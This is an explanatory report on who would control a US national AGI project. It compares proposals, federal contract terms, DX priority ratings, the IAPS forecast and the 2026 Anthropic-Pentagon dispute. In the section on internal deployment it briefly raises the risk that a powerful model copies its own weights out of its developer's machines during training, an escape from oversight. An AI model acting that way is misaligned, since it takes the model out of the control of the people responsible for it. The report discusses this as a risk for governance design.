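# Who Would Control a US National AGI Project: How Proposed Designs Divide Authority Between the State and the Labs

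## National AGI projects: the terms and the main proposals

In a national AGI project, a national government leads, funds or organizes an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. American writers usually compare such an effort to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that produced the atomic bomb. People in Silicon Valley had talked about an AGI version for years before the idea reached an official document in November 2024. The first item in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission can only advise. Its *Recommendations* page describes it as a legislative-branch body that Congress created in October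 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security.

A former lab employee, a security consultancy and independent researchers have also proposed plans, some before this one and some after. Two large ventures already exist. The plans differ on who could start or stop training a model and who could decide how people use it afterwards. Some leave both points open. To follow the disagreement, readers need a few technical terms and some idea of who makes these decisions now.

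### The technical terms

Definitions of AGI vary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the definition given above, under which a single system could do the work of a tax lawyer, a chip designer and a biologist. The commission sets a higher bar, defining AGI as a system that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

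Most writers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish it from systems that beat humans at most cognitive tasks. They expect those systems to come first and to become superintelligent as they grow to surpass humanity in everything of strategic importance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes how that might happen in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In his scenario, a hundred million AGIs work on AI research and make ten years of progress in one year. The distinction matters for a national project because a program with a mandate to acquire AGI might fulfill it just as, on Aschenbrenner's account, the most dangerous year begins.

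A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Fortune (2026) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples. Google's lab is called Google DeepMind.

Compute is the chips and data centers that labs use to train and run their models. It is expensive and slow to build. According to Pham's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay for the *Hamiltonian Journal*, a single AI campus can need a gigawatt of power, and the wait for a grid connection reaches seven years in some places. This is one reason so much writing about national AGI projects is about electricity.

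A training run is the compute-intensive process that produces or improves a model. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. One such run produced GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was arguably the best available for most of 2023. Hastings-Woodhouse cites forecasts that by 2030 a lab could use 10,000 times as much compute on a model. A large run lasts weeks or months. Someone has to decide to start it, and that person or someone else can stop it before it finishes.

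A training run produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, so a spy who copies a frontier model's weights gets the model without paying for the training. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that it may be impossible to keep weights from a determined state without government help. Much of the case for government involvement rests on this point.

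Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally or internally. External deployment includes opening a chatbot to the public or installing a model for a customer. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Internal deployment is use by the organization that built the model, such as when a lab uses a new model for its own research before any outsider has seen it.

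Internal deployment is easy to overlook because a company can use a model without launching it or telling anyone outside. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that catastrophic risks could still arise at this stage. Someone could steal the weights, or the developers could misuse the model. A sufficiently powerful model might even copy its own weights out of the company's machines before training had finished. If that is right, a body whose authority begins at public release could be too late to prevent these harms.

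### Who decides in December 2026

For now, the executives and boards of AI companies decide when to begin a training run, what to do with the model internally and when to release it. As of early December 2026, no federal law in force requires the companies to get approval for training or release.

The companies also write most of their own safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse compared their published safety frameworks in September 2025 and found three different schedules for testing models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tested each time "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind after a sixfold increase. Each company chose its own number, perhaps for good technical reasons.

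In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government of plans to train models using more than 10^26 floating-point operations and to share their safety test results. Companies did not need the government's permission to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

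Trump issued his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a process through which labs can voluntarily share their most advanced cyber models with the government. Fortune reports that Trump had called off an earlier signing because he disliked the text, and that he told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. This provision limits only how officials can use that section, and does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or a president from signing a different order.

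A further order and an accord with industry followed on September 29, 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. They made voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

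The promises had no deadlines until December. Each company has now agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to aim for a compliance review by an independent committee of its board by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Under this arrangement, an auditor hired by the company and members of its own board do the checking. Neither the accord nor the new deadlines give a federal official the right to stop a training run.

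Practice may have moved ahead of the law. Congress is considering three serious proposals for a federal regulator, one of which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, remark in passing that this requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, but they do not spell out the evidence. If they are right, labs already seek something like informal approval from the government before a major release. That is compatible with section 3(c), since a company can think it prudent to wait for approval that no law requires. It is much less clear what would happen if a company decided not to wait.

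*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safety guardrails. The report comes from a small news site and deserves some caution. If it is accurate, a federal agency has already restricted where a lab may send its models. Even then, the company would still decide whether to train a model and whether to offer it to Americans, because export controls apply only to transfers abroad or to foreign nationals.

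### The proposals and ventures since 2024

Most people who propose a national project think this arrangement cannot last. Aschenbrenner calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence, and predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. This is mainly a forecast, though he plainly thinks the alternatives are worse. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI asserts that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs, and treats this espionage as grounds for deeper government involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized project is likely or desirable, but asks how to make one less dangerous if it happens.

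The table lists the main proposals and two existing ventures, Stargate and the Genesis Mission. Stargate builds data centers, with its hub in Texas. The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy initiative to build a shared AI platform for scientific research.

| Date | Proposal or venture | Author or sponsor | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | The Project | Aschenbrenner | Joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, perhaps through defense contracts |
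| November 2024 | "Manhattan Project-like program" | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Multiyear federal contracts with private companies |
| January 2025 | Stargate | OpenAI, SoftBank and partners | Private company |
| April 2025 | *America's Superintelligence Project* | Gladstone AI | Deeper federal involvement in securing frontier research |
| September 2025 | Centralized AGI project | Hastings-Woodhouse | Single project under direct government control |
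| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Trump administration, by executive order | Department of Energy program using the national laboratories |
| 2026 | Shareholding proposals | Various | Federal ownership of shares in AI companies |

### What "national project" covers

The Manhattan Project comes up in connection with nearly all of these, even those with little else in common. Trump's order on the Genesis Mission describes it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as Pham notes. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, also asked for "moonshot" programs on the Manhattan model in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a January 2025 memo to the president. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a review in The New Atlantis, describes Stargate as a step toward an AGI Manhattan Project too.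 The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP at its peak, which would be about $100 billion today, and investors had committed roughly that much a year to Stargate. The two are similar in the size of their budgets, but Stargate is a private company.

The term "national AGI project" therefore covers arrangements ranging from purchase contracts to government laboratories. Under the commission's plan, the government would mainly be a customer, signing large contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. At the other end of the range, the Genesis Mission can use the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories and federal supercomputers. Aschenbrenner expects something in between, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He concedes in a footnote that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction. Companies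 help make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished weapon.

Pham's own proposal is a federally chartered "National AGI Consortium." In this field, a consortium normally means two or more labs working in one centrally coordinated project, so the name alone would probably mislead readers about his design. Pham's consortium would coordinate power supply and shared compute and pay for basic research on safety and evaluation, but it could not develop proprietary AGI products. Private companies would hold the majority on its board, and the labs would go on training their own models, presumably on their own authority.

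Federal funding does not always bring federal control either. Pham's proposal is modeled partly on SEMATECH, a consortium of fourteen American semiconductor firms that the government helped fund from the late 1980s. The Department of Defense paid half of the consortium's $200 million annual budget, but the member companies set the research agenda.

Barnett and Scher define their "US National Project" by its aim: the US government races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They consider this unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an international halt. Their definition doesn't settle who would control the project, because a government could pursue the same aim through contractors, a merged company or its own staff, and a different person might be able to call off a training run in each case. They add that earlier descriptions of such scenarios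 are often vague. Aschenbrenner, whose chapter is one of the descriptions they draw on, more or less agrees. He wants a "sane chain of command" for superintelligence but writes that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out".

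## What final authority over training and deployment means

Two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran into this vagueness in 2025 when they tried to forecast whether a national project would happen. Nobody can put a probability on "some form of government AGI project" without first deciding what would count as one. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, chose a strict definition. They call a project government-led only if the US government does both of these things:

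- It decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model.
- It acquires the final model, and therefore decides how to deploy it, or whether to deploy it at all.

The definition requires final authority over both training and deployment because AI can cause harm while a lab is developing it as well as after deployment. Officials meet the definition if they have authority over starting and stopping, even if a private company carries out the training and picks the data. The authority can sit with any federal agency, Congress, the president, or a new body.

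### Two near misses and a spare copy

Anderson-Samways and Delaney illustrate the definition with two scenarios that fall short of it. In one, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run, and the president can stop the run if safety or security looks bad. The president never steps in, and the company trains and deploys its model. This project is not government-led, because the government never acquires the model.

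They do not count the president's inaction against the scenario, so an unused power to stop a training run apparently satisfies the training condition. That seems right, because a right to settle disagreements exists even when nobody disagrees. But the president in this scenario can only halt a run, not order a reluctant company to begin one. The definition does not separate the power to start a run from the power to stop one, and a government that feared losing a race might care much more about starting.

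In the other scenario, a law requires any company that trains a model with certain characteristics, such as military importance, to give the government a copy. Officials play no part in training the model and have no control over its development.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney add that a combination of the two scenarios could meet their definition. Congress could create a halting power and pass a mandatory-copy law without buying chips or hiring researchers, and the result might count as a government-led project even though it would look nothing like Los Alamos.

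They also allow a contractor to keep a copy of the model, so a project can pass the test while a company remains free to use the same model for its own purposes. But the government must be able to deploy its own copy as it sees fit, and the power to regulate the contractor's deployment would not be enough.

Separating military and civilian products rarely causes trouble with aircraft. Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government, as Aschenbrenner points out, while it develops and sells civilian jets freely. A general-purpose model is harder to split because the same weights might both plan a military campaign and do somebody's taxes. A contract would have to specify what the company may do with its copy.

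### Funding, ownership, possession and knowledge

Final authority is the recognized right to settle a decision when the parties disagree. A party that pays for the project or has the weights, for example, may not have this right, though people often infer that it does because funding and possession are easier to observe.

Funding is the most common source of confusion. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, identify a Manhattan Project-like AGI effort by its massive funding and strategic urgency. Such an effort would have, very roughly, ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. They note that it could consist of secret support for private companies rather than scientists gathered at a remote government site. An effort could therefore fit their description even if no official ever made a decision about a training run.

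Paying a lab does not automatically give the government final authority over training and deployment. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms still prohibited some military uses of its Claude models, and the Pentagon could not lift those prohibitions by itself.

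Ownership gives more leverage than funding, but owners do not always run what they own. For example, the Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but a private partner operates it. An owner can usually replace the managers eventually, but that is a slow way to settle a dispute over a training run that lasts a few weeks. Authority can also exist without ownership, as with the president who reads the daily reports and can halt a run at a company in which the government has no stake.

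Possessing the weights is also distinct from having authority over the model. A spy can run a stolen copy without any right to, and the president can hold the halting power without having a copy. Even a lawful holder may be unable to use the model as it wants. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks that government users requested. Whoever trains a model therefore decides some of how it can be used. A government with its own copy could try to retrain it, but only if it had the staff and the compute.

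Knowing what a model can do is of little use without the authority to act on it. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which will assess the models' capabilities and security before their public release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. If the center's staff found something alarming and the company still wanted to release the model, the center would need some other legal power to prevent the release.

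The reverse problem, in which officials hold every legal power in the IAPS definition but don't know when to use it, may be worse. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside the companies, which could leave the government unprepared for a sudden acceleration. In July 2026, Justice Department lawyers argued in court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026).

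### When does a training run start?

The definition works best if developing a model is a discrete event. Anderson-Samways and Delaney count a project from the start of the training run, through any later enhancements, until the system reaches the capability threshold in their forecast. They concede that training may come to work very differently, in which case they would count the final concerted push that produces the system, whatever form it takes. An official who has to approve that push in advance cannot know that it will be the final one, though a forecaster can identify it afterwards.

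If AI models do most of the work of improving models, the most important decision may be to let a finished model start on its successor. The lab would give the model compute and a research agenda, which is internal deployment, and would not need to begin a large training run at that point. An agency with authority only over training runs would have no say in that decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also treats this as a separate matter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five principles. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and another is a more general measure to pace frontier development.

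Suppose an AI system speeds up research on algorithms tenfold, so that researchers could make thirty months' progress in three. If the government banned the next training run for three months but let this research continue, the lab would begin the run with thirty months' worth of new ideas. The delay might make the run more dangerous, unless the lab had spent the time on safety. For comparing designs, "starting" therefore has to cover any large commitment of compute to producing or improving a frontier model, including research that existing models carry out.

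### The delay case

The first test case is adapted from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He expects the year after AGI to involve hard choices on poor information. In his example, safety measurements look ambiguous, there are signs that the next generation of AI might go wrong, and intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The project must decide whether to "delay the next training run by 3 months" to gain confidence. In the version used here, the theft is uncertain. Safety results are ambiguous, a rival may have stolen the weights, and someone must decide whether to postpone the next training run by three months.

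The relevant facts would probably be split between the lab's researchers, who would understand the safety results, and the intelligence agencies, which would have the evidence of theft. Either group could sway the decision by how it presented what it knew. Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would handle this competently, but he thinks startups would do worse.

A milder version has already happened. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei revealed on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the details. The company moved pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to give itself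 time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a three-month delay could erase a lab's whole lead over American competitors and a quarter to a half of its lead over China. Anthropic made this decision itself, and as far as outsiders know, no one else with a claim to make it objected, so the episode is weak evidence about who would prevail in a dispute.

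### The deployment case

In the second test case, a lab has finished a model, and the government and the lab disagree about whether or how anyone may use it. The government might want a use that the lab refuses, or the lab might want a release that the government opposes. A design can give final authority to different parties in these two situations, since an agency with the power to block a release may have no power to demand one.

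Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over a refusal of this kind in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. There was also a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation already under way. The D.C. Circuit said this dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

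In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Fortune reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic then sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers.

Anthropic won one case and lost the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarizes her ruling as saying that the Pentagon may decide Anthropic's restrictions make Claude the wrong product and buy something else, but may not use powers outside the contract dispute to punish a company for refusing its terms. In September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law on supply chain security.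 That ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

On this evidence, neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon had final authority over military use of Claude. Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, the Pentagon could stop using the product, and the disagreement ended in a separation. The Pentagon could accept this because another company was ready to supply it. If only one lab had AGI, separation would leave the military without AGI, so the government would have to accept the lab's terms or look for a legal way to override them, perhaps through the Defense Production Act (DPA).

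### Five questions for every design

To find out who would prevail in these two cases, it helps to ask the same questions about each proposal:

1. Who can start a training run, or set existing models to work on the next one?
2. Who can stop it?
3. Who holds the weights?
4. Who decides how anyone uses the finished model, inside the project and outside it?
5. Who can dismiss the people in charge?

The IAPS definition does not cover dismissal, and probably did not need to, since it was written for a forecast. Dismissal matters for control because a leader who can lose the job over a decision does not really have final authority over it. Formal rights of dismissal can also fail. Aschenbrenner remarks that the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him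 within a week. For a government project, he suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, which would give Congress a say in appointments but not in removals.

The table gives answers to the five questions for the IAPS scenarios. Some are inferences, because Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe each scenario in only a sentence or two.

| | President can halt a run | Law requires a copy | Contractor keeps a copy |
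|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts? | Company | Company | Government |
| Who stops? | President or company | Company | Government |
| Who holds the weights? | Company | Company and government | Company and government |
| Who decides use? | Company | Each for its own copy | Government for its copy; the contract governs the other |
| Who can dismiss the leadership? | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
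| Government-led? | No | No | Yes |

### The five forms of a government-led project

Anderson-Samways and Delaney divide government-led projects into five non-overlapping forms. The last column of the next table gives the average probability that participants in their forecasting workshop assigned to each form.

| Form | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs in one centralized project, or merges them | 14% |
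| Single contractor | One private lab voluntarily signs a contract and does the work from beginning to end | 9% |
| Government lab | One government lab does the work from beginning to end | 4% |
| Nationalization | The project begins at a private lab, and a government lab takes it over and completes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one private lab to develop the system | 3% |

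A government lab is one that a government agency majority-owns, or one where officials make up most of the management or board. A company that the government nationalized before the final project began would count as a government lab. "Nationalization" covers only a takeover partway through the project, whether of the whole company, the project team and its resources, or just the partly trained weights.

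Anderson-Samways and Delaney count an agreement as a contract even if officials pressured the company into signing it. They reserve "compulsion" for cases where the government uses a legal instrument, such as Title I of the DPA, to make the company accept the work. A "voluntary" contractor could therefore be a company that signed because it feared something worse.

These labels describe how a project is organized. All five forms satisfy both IAPS conditions because Anderson-Samways and Delaney defined them that way, but a real consortium or contract might satisfy neither. SEMATECH's members, for instance, set its agenda. Knowing that a proposal involves a "consortium" therefore doesn't answer the five questions.

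### The IAPS forecast

The workshop participants estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire a system called AIR-10, assuming that developers in the United States first build it by the end of 2035.

AIR-10 is an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new architectures. The definition excludes teams that engineer large training runs or design hardware. In principle, one could test for AIR-10 by giving some teams ten weeks to work without any AI from after 2022 and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results blind. Anderson-Samways and Delaney note that the threshold fits the tenfold speed-up that Aschenbrenner expects from AGI. AIR-10 is narrower than AGI in the usual sense, since a system could transform AI research and still perform poorly in other fields, such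 as tax law.

Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in the three-hour online workshop. Between them, the experts had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory, an intelligence research agency and two large AI companies. The organizers used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a relative of the Delphi method in which participants revise their estimates but do not have to reach a consensus. Participants first made private forecasts. They then read one another's reasoning under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator from RAND and submitted final numbers.

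Their central estimates averaged 34 percent, with forecasters averaging 28 percent and policy experts 40 percent. The organizers also asked for a 90 percent interval. Because a probability for a one-off event has no obvious margin of error, they defined the interval as the range in which an ideal forecaster with all obtainable information would probably land. On average, it ran from 11 to 61 percent.

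The consortium and the single contractor make up about two thirds of the 34 percent, and both rely on private labs' cooperation or at least their consent. The two coercive forms, nationalization and compulsion, together make up 7 percentage points.

If a government-led project built AIR-10, participants gave on average a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would have primary control of it. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16 percent chance of a project under military or intelligence control, assuming AIR-10 arrives in the United States by 2035. Participants who leaned toward military or intelligence control cited the Pentagon's large budget and said national security was the main reason to have a project. Others pointed to the Energy Department's supercomputers, or worried that military control would shut out the foreign nationals who work at leading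 labs.

The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five overlapping reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble AI in some respect. Anderson-Samways and Delaney worked out how often a government-led project had produced the innovations in each class:

- 78 percent of megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1 percent of GDP
- 63 percent of ambitious scientific and engineering projects
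- 57 percent of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses
- 40 percent of general-purpose technologies
- 23 percent of past AI developments

A simple statistical model that weights the classes equally gives AIR-10 a 59 percent chance of coming from a government-led project, with an interval of 21 to 88 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether one thinks of AGI mainly as a very expensive project or mainly as more AI. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but not by much. Initial forecasts accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in final ones. The final forecasts were well below the historical model's estimate and well above that of the forecasting site Metaculus, which at the time gave a 13 percent chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI".

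These numbers come from only eleven people, although the organizers cite evidence that larger groups add little accuracy. They found only two studies that support the Delphi method's accuracy over such long periods, and they say the true uncertainty could be wider than the published intervals.

Because the definition requires both conditions, the 34 percent forecast excludes every future in which the government supervises training closely, or acquires the model as soon as it exists, without meeting both. The forecast therefore implies a greater than 34 percent chance that Washington gets a large say over AGI.

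### How the participants' reasons look after 2026

Four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, because of pro-market principles or a shortage of expertise. The September 2026 accord with six AI companies gave more reason to expect this. Basu (2026) summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House is weighing whether to make the framework binding. Even if it were binding, the companies would keep their models, and it would fall short of the IAPS definition.

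The shortage of expertise probably persists. Four participants argued that government labs were too far behind in compute and talent to build AIR-10 first, and that none was trying to catch up. The claim that none was trying has become harder to defend since the Genesis Mission began, but that program relies heavily on industry. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that officials met representatives of 24 technology companies at the program's first official meeting in December 2025.

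Another four thought AIR-10 might arrive too soon for a slow-moving government to organize a project. This argument also looks stronger now, because the head of a frontier lab is asking for laws against full recursive self-improvement, which he probably wouldn't do if he thought it was decades away. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants responded to the development of AGI. Those who saw a large advantage in being first wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. A president might be willing to do that, but it would be a risky way to set up a chain of command.

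Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system that already existed than to build one. The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI fit this expectation, since it sought access to models the companies had trained on their own initiative.

One participant doubted that officials would find AIR-10 attention-grabbing. That doubt is weaker now, because the September accord was explicitly about "Super Intelligence" and top officials seem to be paying attention to the subject. It is less clear that they would recognize AIR-10 itself, which might show up only as faster progress inside one company.

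Three participants, however, thought competition with China could force the government to act, particularly if China seemed close to matching or overtaking the United States. If Amodei is right that the United States leads by 6 to 12 months, China is not quite that close. He also notes that the White House has taken steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. Neither the lead nor these steps would matter much immediately after a confirmed theft of model weights.

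Participants had suggested that safety-focused companies would want to work with the government to gain influence over speed and precautions. The Anthropic dispute is evidence against this, because Anthropic turned out to care more about its restrictions than about keeping the Pentagon's business. But OpenAI's quick deal supports the view that some lab will always volunteer, which makes a single contractor more plausible and compulsion less necessary. The dispute also makes a consortium look less promising, and two participants had already doubted that rival companies could work together effectively.

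On balance, the events of 2026 suggest a probability below 34 percent for the next few years. They are much weaker evidence about the period to 2035, which includes two presidential elections. Five of the eleven participants thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Anderson-Samways and Delaney add that the government might outspend the whole industry after a major shock.

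## Federal contracts and priority ratings: the 2024 commission's recommendation

The most official proposal for a national project also centers on government spending. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the government speed up AGI development with large contracts and priority access to equipment. A government can provide both without gaining any authority over training runs.

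### What the commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, and the AGI program comes first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. They asked Congress to establish and fund the program, and among other things to:

- give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money to match, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others"
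- direct the secretary of defense to assign a DX rating, the highest priority a US defense order can carry, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem"

The commissioners did not name a budget, a lead agency or a director, and they left it unclear who would own the resulting model. They wanted a program dedicated to "acquiring" AGI, which suggests that the government would own it. But they described the goal of the contracts as "U.S. AGI leadership", which the country could achieve while private labs held every copy of the weights.

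All 12 commissioners, whom congressional leaders of both parties appoint, voted for the report. Their advice is not binding, but their ideas sometimes reach legislation. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Mike Kuiken says the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, came from the commission. He adds that the commission looks at future problems while congressional staff deal with the most urgent ones. A charitable reader could therefore take the AGI recommendation as an early sketch for Congress to fill in.

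### How a DX rating works

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act, has two ratings, DO and DX. If a supplier cannot meet every deadline, it must put DO orders ahead of unrated ones and DX orders ahead of both. Most rated military orders are DO. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few very urgent programs, such as the mine-resistant vehicles it rushed to Iraq in 2007.

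Suppose a Texas factory makes cooling units for data centers. It can finish 100 units by June 30 and another 100 in July, and it has three orders due on June 30:

| Customer | Rating | Order placed | Units ordered | Delivered by June 30 | Delivered in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud company | None | January | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Air Force base | DO | March | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Lab in the national AGI project | DX | May | 70 | 70 | 0 |

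The lab gets all its units first, even though it ordered last. The factory cannot reject the lab's order just because it had already promised units to the others, and it cannot charge the lab extra for priority. The cloud company generally cannot win damages for the delay, because the Act protects suppliers when complying with it makes them late on other orders. If the factory could make 180 units by the deadline, everyone would get their units on time and the ratings would make no difference.

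The factory must also pass the DX rating on to its suppliers when it orders pumps and fans for the lab's units, and those suppliers must do the same with their own. This could help a project a good deal if it were short of transformers or servers. But the rules do not bind foreign factories, and the chipmaker TSMC has made most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

The rating has no further effect on the 70 units after they arrive. The lab may use it only to get what it needs for the rated work. The rating does not give the Pentagon ownership of the units or the power to choose which model the lab trains in the building they cool, stop the training or demand the weights. Officials would need a contract term or some other legal power for any of those.

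A rating for the whole "ecosystem" might also be less useful than it sounds. When two DX-rated orders conflict, the supplier fills the one with the earlier required delivery date first. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had DX-rated orders for the same equipment, the rating would give none of them an advantage over the others. The Pentagon could instead rate only one lab's orders, which would give it real influence over which lab reached AGI first but much less over what that lab did afterward.

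### What a development contract gives the government

The standard terms of federal contracts predate large AI models, and they give the government less than one might expect for a customer paying the bills. In Pentagon contracts, its rights to software depend mainly on who paid for the development:

- If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights. It can use, copy and share the software for any purpose.
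- If the government and the company shared the cost, the government can use the software itself and share it with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial purposes. This restriction usually expires after five years.
- If the company paid for everything, the government's rights are narrow. For a commercial product, it normally gets the same license as other customers.

Labs have already spent billions of private dollars on their models, so a federal contract would probably pay to improve a model that already exists. Federal contracting rules try to separate the parts that each side funded. That can work for an aircraft, because the government may have paid for the radar and the company for the engine. But further training can change weights throughout a model, so nobody could identify the ones the government had paid for. The rules also do not clearly say how to classify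 weights, so the government and the lab could dispute whether they count as software at all.

The contract should also list the weights among the items that the company must deliver, because the government's right to use them has little value if they stay on the company's servers. A company normally keeps the patents on inventions it makes under a federal contract and gives the government a free license, but labs protect much of their most valuable knowledge as trade secrets, which a patent license doesn't cover.

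The government has more power when it wants to stop the work. It can end almost any contract for its own convenience, as long as it pays for the work already done and a reasonable profit on that work. If the contract required the company to deliver the finished weights, officials could then generally demand the partly trained ones. Many research contracts also let the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, suspend work for up to 90 days. However, the multiyear contracts in the commission's plan could weaken the government's threat to quit, because it usually owes a cancellation charge if it ends such a contract early.

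Officials can normally reject a product that does not meet the contract's specification. Under a research contract, however, the government often reimburses the company's costs in return for only a promise of best efforts, so it may have to pay even if the research fails. A specification for AGI would also be hard to write. If a model matched humans in every cognitive domain but did not surpass the best of them, the lab and the contracting officer would argue over whether it met the commission's demanding definition.

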